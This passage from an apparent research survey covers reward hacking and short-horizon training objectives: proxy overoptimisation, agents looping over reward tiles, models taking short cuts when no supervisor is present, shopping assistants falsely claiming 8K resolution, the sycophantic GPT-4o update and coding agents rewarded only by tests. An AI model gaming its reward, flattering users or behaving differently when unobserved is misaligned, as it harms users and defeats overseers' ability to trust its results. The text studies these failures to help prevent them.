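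Developers commonly discourage such drift with a penalty for actions the base policy would have been unlikely to choose. This penalty can miss the problem over many steps, because small changes in action add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulated patient with diabetes, where the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritised spending less on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions while the patient's blood glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The best penalties on changes in action left the true reward no higher than the base policy's. A penalty that also covered the situations the policy reached improved on the base policy's true reward by about a third, which was most of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward.

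For a chat assistant whose episodes are single replies, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and neither covers what the customer does with the television next week.

### A worked example of selection

A developer is choosing among many candidate policies. Each has a real quality x and a tendency z to borrow from the future, for instance by pressing customers for a sale today at the expense of their trust. Zero is the ideal amount of borrowing. The two vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The window reward W counts borrowing as a gain, while the true value V subtracts a cost that grows with its square:

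W = x + z and V = x − 0.5z².

The covariance of W and V is 1 and their variances are 2 and 1.5, so their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. A developer who examined a random sample of policies would find that those with higher rewards generally have higher true value.

Now fix W. On average, half of it comes from quality and half from borrowing, so x and z both have mean W/2, each with a variance of 1/2. The average of z² is then W²/4 + 1/2, which gives

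E[V | W] = W/2 − W²/8 − 1/4.

Among policies with training reward W, the average long-term value is highest at W = 2, where it equals 0.25. It falls to −0.25 at W = 4 and −1.75 at W = 6, compared with an average of −0.5 over all policies. Policies with W above about 4.45 are therefore worse on average than a policy chosen at random. Only about one policy in 1,200 scores that high, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain roughly one.

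Training finds such policies because it searches for high scores. The simplest kind of search draws n policies at random and keeps the one with the highest W:

| Policies tried | Average W of the winner | Average V of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | −0.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | −1.3 |

Trying ten policies is clearly better than trying one, but trying 1,000 is worse. The reward rises in every row, so it doesn't show where true value starts to fall. Real quality also rises, because x averages half of W, but the harm from borrowing grows faster.

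The result depends on the shape of that cost. If each unit of borrowing cost c, so that V = x − cz, the average of V at a given W would be (1 − c)W/2. A higher reward would then always mean a higher average value if c were below 1, and a lower one if c were above 1. In the second case, W and V would be negatively correlated, which a random sample would show. The reward is misleading in the example because the cost is small across the range of ordinary policies and large beyond it.

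Pure measurement error would not produce the decline either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward is also normally distributed, selecting the output with the highest proxy score partly selects for favourable noise, so its true reward tends to be lower than its score. On average, though, the true reward still rises with the score.

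*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises recent theorems on how the link between proxy and goal changes as selection becomes stronger. Selection stays useful when very large values of the goal are more common than very large gaps between proxy and goal. When large gaps are more common, the link can disappear or reverse, and in the worst cases true value falls without limit. The worked example is one of these worst cases. Its gap, z + 0.5z², reaches 8 when z is only a little over 3, while a quality of 8 practically never occurs. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and a developer rarely knows which family applies.

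### How far a proxy can be trusted

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimising language models' replies against an imperfect reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised replies against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n replies and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As optimisation continued, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

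Two short formulas fitted the gold reward R well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the starting model's:

- best of n replies: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and β the later damage. The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β under the first formula and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Overoptimisation was therefore regular enough to forecast, but they could forecast it only because they had a gold reward to measure. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's score.

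Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training, so that the proxy is trained on the new behaviour. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting training into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. This remedy suits proxy faults but not cut-off faults, because the raters in every round would stop watching at the same point.

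The gold reward has the same limitation because it scored replies rather than their consequences. Gao and colleagues also note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The reinforcement learning formula again fitted the results when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold reward, with half the typical error of a simple quadratic curve.

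Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data to the picture. In their theory the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. K should therefore grow in proportion to log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Data also run into steeply diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41 per cent.

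They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed the predicted curve closely. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. They used the gold model to locate each peak, so a developer without an independent measure of quality would know roughly how the safe limit grows with data but not what it is.

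A much more pessimistic result concerns agents that can optimise almost without limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain to remain safe under such optimisation. If the objective scores outcomes, not the actions that led to them, the proxy needs at least D/p bits, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. For example, if the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

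The basic theorem of Marklund and colleagues assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the requirement remains enormous. That argument assumes that either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. If the groups are so broad that a capable agent can reach at least one outcome in most of them, the factor 1/p shrinks and the bound becomes much weaker.

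Another of their theorems, however, shows that under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if optimisation is weak enough. This agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured. Maier and colleagues conclude from the later fall that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. But the experiments show that developers can forecast it when they have a trustworthy independent measure. They often have no such measure for harm in the tail, so the argument for a limit is stronger there.

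### More capable agents and sudden changes

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran the best-known early test of what happens as agents improve. They built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to Covid-19, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, using networks of very different sizes, and then measured the true reward.

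| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
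| Covid-19 | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

As networks grew, most proxies that measured the wrong thing lowered the true reward, but most that only gave the reward terms the wrong weights did not. In one of the harmless cases, agents rewarded for surviving in Riverraid without shooting earned more game points as their networks grew, because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. The other Riverraid proxy that did no harm as networks grew still lowered the true reward with longer training, after an initial improvement.

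In four cases the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy. The agents that blocked the slip road are one example. In the Covid-19 simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before many signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it was politically damaging, which the proxy did not measure. The proxy reward rose quickly at these transitions, and a developer could easily mistake that rise for a breakthrough. The drop in true reward was hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks.

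When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward used in training stayed about the same while the true reward fell. More frequent testing for infection had a similar but smaller effect in the Covid-19 simulation. In most of the environments, the two rewards were also positively correlated across repeated runs of the trained agent, as in the worked example.

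The study provides more evidence about faulty proxies than about time cut-offs. Only one of its proxies was too narrow in scope, and it covered too little of the road, not too short a time. What counted as harm also depended on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the agent's treatment lowered the patient's health risk but cost more than a poorer patient might want to pay. Laidlaw and colleagues later reversed the roles, with health as the true reward and cost in the proxy, and still found reward hacking.

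Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. This may be because Pan's smaller networks could not carry out the harmful strategy, while both of Gao's language models could already write the replies that the proxy scored too highly. If so, greater capability would matter most when it makes a new strategy possible.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds. They gave the models an observed reward and tracked a hidden reward that reflected the intended task. In a boat race, the models earned observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. They learned to step back and forth over a single arrow instead of completing laps. For the two larger models, the observed reward rose to about 22, while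 the hidden reward ended near zero, out of a possible 50 or so.

In another task, taking a short cut lowered the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor was present, but it always lowered the hidden reward. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 on observed reward and 25 on hidden reward. Before training, all the models had scored near the bottom on both measures, with no comparable gap. Training therefore created the gap without making the models worse, so by the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues this is a shortfall rather than reward hacking. The observed reward still greatly overstated the progress.

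Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to too little exploration. The models quickly found a strategy that earned reward and then never tried the safer one, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Crediting individual steps, prompting the models to explore and showing them more of their own history did not help. Rising reward did accompany better performance in a task where the observed reward matched the intended one and the grid layout changed between training and testing.

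Developers can look for warning signals other than reward. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare each new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Their best detector for the Covid-19 simulation ranked a harmful policy as more suspect than an acceptable one 88 per cent of the time, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Other signals come from inside the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models learn to judge whether their own answers are correct, then to predict whether the proxy will accept them, and then to reason about exploits, all before frequent reward hacking begins. Developers may therefore be able to measure a gradual build-up before an abrupt change in behaviour. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng,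 Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of a model's parameter updates shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Keeping the updates close to the clean directions delayed hacking in mathematical reasoning tasks.

These signals depend on a difference between solving the task and exploiting the proxy. A cut-off fault may not produce that difference, because the agent does the rewarded task well and the harm comes afterwards.

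## Human feedback given before the consequences are known

A customer who rates the shop's assistant before the television arrives is predicting how the purchase will turn out, mostly from what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues study how training on such ratings can reward the assistant for making the customer too hopeful.

### How an answer can distort its own rating

Liang and colleagues split the customer's experience into the chat and the period after it, in which the customer buys something or doesn't and lives with the result. What the customer really gains is U, the discounted sum of rewards over that later period. Someone who rates the assistant at once does not know U and can only average it over what they now believe about the world. Liang and colleagues call this average the foresight value:

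foresight value = average of U if the world is as the customer believes after the chat.

The hindsight value averages the same sum, but takes the state of the world from a source that the chat cannot affect:

hindsight value = average of U if the world is as a model that has not seen the chat predicts.

In both cases the chat can change what the customer does, as advice should. The foresight value is the only one where the chat can also change how well the purchase seems to turn out.

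Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the only one on offer lacks it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the customer believes with probability q that the television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The customer buys nothing after an honest answer, which gives a value of 0. A false claim that raises q to 0.9 gives a foresight value of 0.8, so an immediate rating favours the false claim. Once the television arrives, the honest answer is still worth 0, but the false claim is worth −1.

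Liang and colleagues address this problem with a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the chat, a language model simulates what the customer decides and how the decision turns out, and the judge sees this outcome before giving a rating.

Even an inaccurate simulator can remove the reward for raising false hopes. Suppose it gives the television 8K resolution with probability w. Buying then has a hindsight value of 2w − 1, and nothing the assistant says can change w. If w is 0.1, a sale scores −0.8, so a false claim that produces a sale is penalised. If the simulator is badly wrong about this television and w is 0.9, a sale scores 0.8 and the same claim is rewarded. The assistant can no longer gain by inflating expectations alone, but it can still gain by steering customers towards whatever the simulator overrates. The method also does not reward honesty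 directly, since a lie that leads someone to the best television produces the same outcome as the truth.

Hindsight also has a window of its own. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees N steps of consequences, the measured difference between two policies is within

γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

of the true difference. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that margin is 92 after a week and 2.5 after a year. A week is long enough to discover the wrong resolution. For an assistant that gradually makes someone worse at deciding for themselves, the judge would need to see much more.

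### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated settings, where an assistant advised a customer on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the true features, and some were unspecified even for it. The assistants were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, judged the conversations and simulated the outcomes. It provided 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

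True utility was measured separately from the rating. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, while DPO trains directly on the comparisons.

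| Training method | When the judge gave feedback | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the chat | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Straight after the chat | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

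When the assistant was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied. Yet their average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71 per cent of them bought something that failed their requirement. As training went on, ratings rose steadily while utility fell. In one example, the assistant told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The version trained with hindsight said that none of the options had it.

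Restaurants and courses showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, and hindsight feedback raised true utility.

The row for the assistant's own model is the best evidence that the method does not need an excellent simulator. A 7-billion-parameter model predicted outcomes less accurately than the 70-billion-parameter one, but most of the benefit remained. This was partly because the task was easy to simulate, as the outcome was mainly whether a product had a listed feature.

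Training on shopping conversations also slightly affected honesty on other tasks. On HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise made-up information, Llama-3-8B's question-answering accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training with immediate feedback, but barely changed, to 0.58, after training with hindsight feedback. This suggests that the habit of exaggerating can spread beyond the task where it was rewarded.

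### What people thought once they knew the outcome

Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, questioned an assistant about products and decided whether to buy. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

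| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings differ by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A developer could have made the comparison precise by recruiting about 3,200 people for each assistant, but if the gap had stayed at 0.05, the developer would only have become more confident in the wrong choice. The ratings given in hindsight differ by more than five standard errors.

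Liang and colleagues found that, among people who used the assistant trained with hindsight, those who gave it higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility. They found no significant correlation among users of the other assistant. A shop could therefore find that higher ratings go with better purchases while its assistant is candid, then remove that correlation by training the assistant on the ratings.

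The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but it covers only a simple case. Participants chose from prepared questions and read answers written in advance. They had no money at stake, and their requirement was something a shop can look up. People who bought nothing received no new information before the second rating, so an assistant that talked someone out of a suitable television would not get a lower second rating for it, although true utility would be lower than if they had bought it.

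Real advice often leads to several further decisions, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture how those decisions interact. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may wait months for the result, which will depend on much besides the advice. The simulator must also stay independent of the chat, because the distortion returns if it treats the assistant's claims as true.

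### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed chatbot provided a much larger but less controlled example. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

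In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation of why a GPT‑4o update was sycophantic, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes preferred the more agreeable reply. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

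Before release, tests on prepared datasets generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of the release tests specifically measured flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

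The A/B test was not fully independent of the new reward. OpenAI uses such tests to look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward had trained the model to get at least good thumbs ratings. Good ratings therefore showed that the training had worked, but were only weak evidence that the model's advice was good.

This case is weaker evidence about short-horizon objectives than OpenAI's first explanation suggests. Because OpenAI changed several things together, outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI also recognised the problem within days, and a specific test for flattery might have caught it before release. Neither account reports what happened to people who acted on the model's encouragement.

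*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) isolates the effect of user approval in a way that OpenAI's accounts cannot. Its researchers trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, as predicted by a reward model, and varied the weight of that reward. They randomly assigned real users to a version with no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight, and collected at least a million prompts for each. More weight brought more "Love" reactions, as the reward model had predicted, but the most heavily weighted version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. Because only the weight differed between versions, the experiment ties this habit to the reward. It does not show whether people were better or worse off later.

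Longer A/B tests have a different problem, because users adapt to the model they are given. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its score without handling any given prompt better, by leading people to send more of the prompts it handles well. For example, a flattering assistant might attract more requests for reassurance. Researchers often discard the first days of a test to let novelty wear off, but this can increase the effect of adaptation. Some adaptation is desirable, however, since people need time to discover what a better model can do.

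### Approval of conversations that may harm the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation if the person's beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

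Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. In a typical case, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, and the user made further claims based on that confirmation. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software.

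The researchers looked for signs of harm that had already happened. They found users acting on a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and regretting an action in 0.018 per cent. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that the assistant drafted, and regretted it at once. These figures are probably too low, because many people would never return to the chat to report what happened. Another model classified the conversations. More than 95 per cent of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

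Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or taken on a judgement that was not their own.

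This resembles the difference between foresight and hindsight ratings in the shopping study. People who have learned that advice turned out badly rate it lower, while those who still believe a falsehood have no reason to. However, the researchers identified harmful actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a poor rating anyway. The data also do not show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

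Sharma and colleagues also suggest that approval may be high because people have a lasting wish to defer. Someone tired of deciding may want to be told what to do and still be content with that a year later. Their approval would then be accurate, and a later rating would match it. The researchers do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They would have to follow the same people over time to tell a lasting wish from a passing one, but their data consist of single conversations.

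Approval from users does not automatically become a training incentive either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each and kept the one the model scored highest. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the kept reply was disempowering. The preference model was therefore less favourable to such replies than users' thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the main reward limited flattery until other changes weakened that reward.

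### The "alignment myopia" argument

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) extend the concern from single answers to months and years of use. They use the term "alignment myopia" for cases where developers focus on users' immediate preferences and give too little attention to later consequences. They argue that today's methods assume these preferences reliably indicate what will benefit users and society over time. They think this assumption fails because an assistant's benefits are usually immediate, while many of its harms build up unnoticed.

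| Area of life | Benefit that a rating can capture | Possible later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work | Weaker skills and critical thinking |
| Relationships | Company, advice on conflicts | Less tolerance for disagreement |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence, lower resilience |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, room to explore | Less trust in one's own judgement |

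Denton and colleagues do not claim that training on ratings is the only cause of these harms, and they accept that many effects can be good. They cite evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network, and that practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot can make the real one easier.

Their argument holds only if sustained use does harm, immediate ratings miss that harm, and training on those ratings makes the harmful behaviour more common. Most of the evidence they collect is about the first condition. In a year-long study of cancer specialists, early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, a delayed harm that a satisfied user might well overlook. But the specialists could have lost expertise by handing over work to any capable tool, however its developers had trained it.

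Research on flattery comes closer to the full argument, because immediate ratings can reward flattery directly. Denton and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering assistants left people less willing to repair a conflict and less inclined to see their own part in it. *Position* cites the same work as evidence that flattery increases dependence. Both papers also cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed personal advice from an AI system but saw no lasting improvement in their well-being. However, the trial did not show the erosion that Denton and colleagues fear.

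Learning is a good test case because an exam can reveal harm that a satisfied student has not noticed. Denton and colleagues report that older tutoring software improved learning, and that newer AI systems can too with careful design and support. Without such support, AI can harm learning, as Bastani and colleagues found in high-school mathematics.

Denton and colleagues suggest that students who already manage their own learning well may be better at avoiding this harm. But many students are still learning to judge when and how to rely on AI, and using it may weaken that ability.

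This mixed evidence counts against any general claim that AI assistance weakens learning over time. It neither confirms nor refutes alignment myopia, because AI can harm learning for reasons other than training on immediate ratings. Support for students seems to make a difference, so how people use a tutor may matter as well as what its developers rewarded. A direct test would compare two versions of the same tutor, one trained on students' immediate ratings and the other on their later exam results.

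Even if the argument is right, developers would still have to decide whose idea of a good life to train towards. Denton and colleagues note that ideas of well-being differ between cultures and that what helps one person may harm others. *Position* therefore proposes an optional mode for long-term well-being, alongside the ordinary assistant. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks with them or challenges them, and could overrule it at any time. The paper concedes that this does not remove all paternalism, since defaults and labels also steer people. Follow-up questions raise privacy problems, and the people who answer them may not be typical.

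### Experiments that train on later outcomes

*Position* describes three kinds of training signal for long-term well-being, which require very different amounts of resources. The least demanding scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. For example, a person who keeps asking whether a date who hasn't replied has lost interest may like being told not to worry, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest assessment. A more demanding method trains a model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it, much like the terminal value in an earlier section. The most demanding compares whole courses of events and ranks conversations higher when people later regret them less. Later approval can also mislead, because an assistant may change what people want in the meantime, as clickbait can change a reader's tastes.

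*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts a set of user behaviours at several known delays instead of one immediate reaction. Developers choose which of these behaviours to reward or penalise. If a chatbot learned to end conversations early, for example, they could see which predicted behaviour had driven the reward and penalise it. The reward is still a forecast, but it is based on records of what users later did instead of a user's mood at the end of a chat. Like any learned reward, it may fail on behaviour that is rare in those records.

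Developers of recommender systems have more experience with delayed rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes tests on Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images. Rewarding recommendations that led people to download images or take screenshots raised the number of weekly users by 0.1 per cent. In another test, the overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed falling engagement and retention among the minority of users outside the site's core group. The developers then used different settings for the two groups, and a month-long experiment showed gains in both engagement and retention. However, Denton and colleagues warn that retention is a poor measure of well-being, because people also return to things that they find addictive.

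The most detailed recent experiment replaces human raters with a simulated business. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), language models bought produce for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. If a model delivered too little to a restaurant, the restaurant ordered less in the following weeks, and the model had to work out why from its records. Its score was the profit for the whole quarter, minus an allowance for future orders lost from neglected customers. This allowance, a simple terminal value, stops a model from profiting by letting customers down just before the quarter ends.

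In early trials, Bansal and colleagues optimised a measure of how well a model restocked individual items each day. The daily score rose while 90-day profit fell, because delivery fees, ageing stock and a shared supply of cash connected each day's purchases to later ones.

They then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the result of the whole quarter. They restored other models' earlier runs at a point between days 60 and 85 and had Qwen continue each run from that point to the end four times. An attempt earned a reward if it finished with more profit than the original run. Since all four attempts shared the same past and the same later chance events, differences in profit between them came from Qwen's decisions.

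Bansal and colleagues also tried using profit in dollars as the reward, with worse results. A crashed attempt counted as a loss of $65,000, so an attempt that finished scored much higher, even if it had earned thousands of dollars less than the original run. The share of attempts that finished fell from 100 to 69 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the simpler reward. They think the crash penalty is a plausible explanation.

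On a business that Qwen had not seen, the trained version lost an average of $4,495 a quarter and the untrained version $5,984. With only 12 quarters for each, the difference of $1,489 had a standard error of $1,133 and could easily be chance. The change in behaviour was clearer, with the model withdrawing its protection against short deliveries 5.8 times a quarter before training and once a quarter afterwards. It lost more than $10,000 in three of the 12 quarters before training and in one of the 12 afterwards.

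The trained model met its commitments to customers but held too little stock to do so cheaply. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases at about two and a half times the wholesale price, often when ordinary suppliers still had stock to sell on credit. Its training covered only the last weeks of a quarter, and Bansal and colleagues suggest starting the training earlier in the quarter, between days 12 and 59.

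## Coding agents rewarded for the current task

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself. Given a task, such as fixing a bug, it reads the project's files, runs commands and edits the code. Developers usually train it on one task at a time, although later tasks start from the code it leaves behind. The training window is therefore one task, and the tail includes all later work on the same code.

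### What the usual reward counts

Most of these rewards come from tests, which are small programs that run part of the code and check the result. Masud, Wasi and colleagues recommend test results as the main reward for fixing reported issues whenever a project has tests to run, in their survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026). *Kimi-Dev* (2025) and *Rufus-Air* (2026) describe agents that receive a reward of 1 if all the task's tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent in *Rufus-Air* may take hundreds of actions before it receives this single reward. Its horizon is long in steps, but the reward still doesn't depend on anything that happens after the task.

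Some rewards also depend on existing behaviour still working. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the training program applies the agent's change to a fresh copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested change, so they fail on the old code. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, check existing behaviour and pass on the old code. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if every test in both groups passes.

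Each training task starts from a fresh copy of the code, so the agent never has to work with its own earlier changes. A tidy fix and a messy one earn the same reward if they pass the same tests, even if the messy one makes the next request much harder. Programmers call this extra work later on technical debt. The reward has a cut-off fault when code does everything the request asked for but is hard to extend. If the code contains a bug that the tests missed, the reward has a proxy fault, because it was already wrong about the current task. Proxy faults are common because tests check only a small part of what people want, as the Qwen Team (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon*.

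### How code changes as agents extend it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them repeatedly extend their own code. It has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program to meet the first specification. At each later checkpoint it receives a new specification and its own code, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent chooses how to organise the code. It never sees the tests.

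In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program can pass the first checkpoint, but it will have far more to rewrite later than one that keeps this logic separate.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, c, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch or loop. Each function has a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with c above 10:

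mass = c × √(lines of code)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 96 and the small ones have 16 each, so erosion is 96/160, or 0.6. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. Seven of the options had nearly identical blocks of code that the agent could have replaced with one shared function. Average erosion was 0.68 in agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects, where it also rose less often and more slowly. The rates of increase are only roughly comparable, because a checkpoint can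 cover a very different amount of work from the interval between two sampled versions of a human project.

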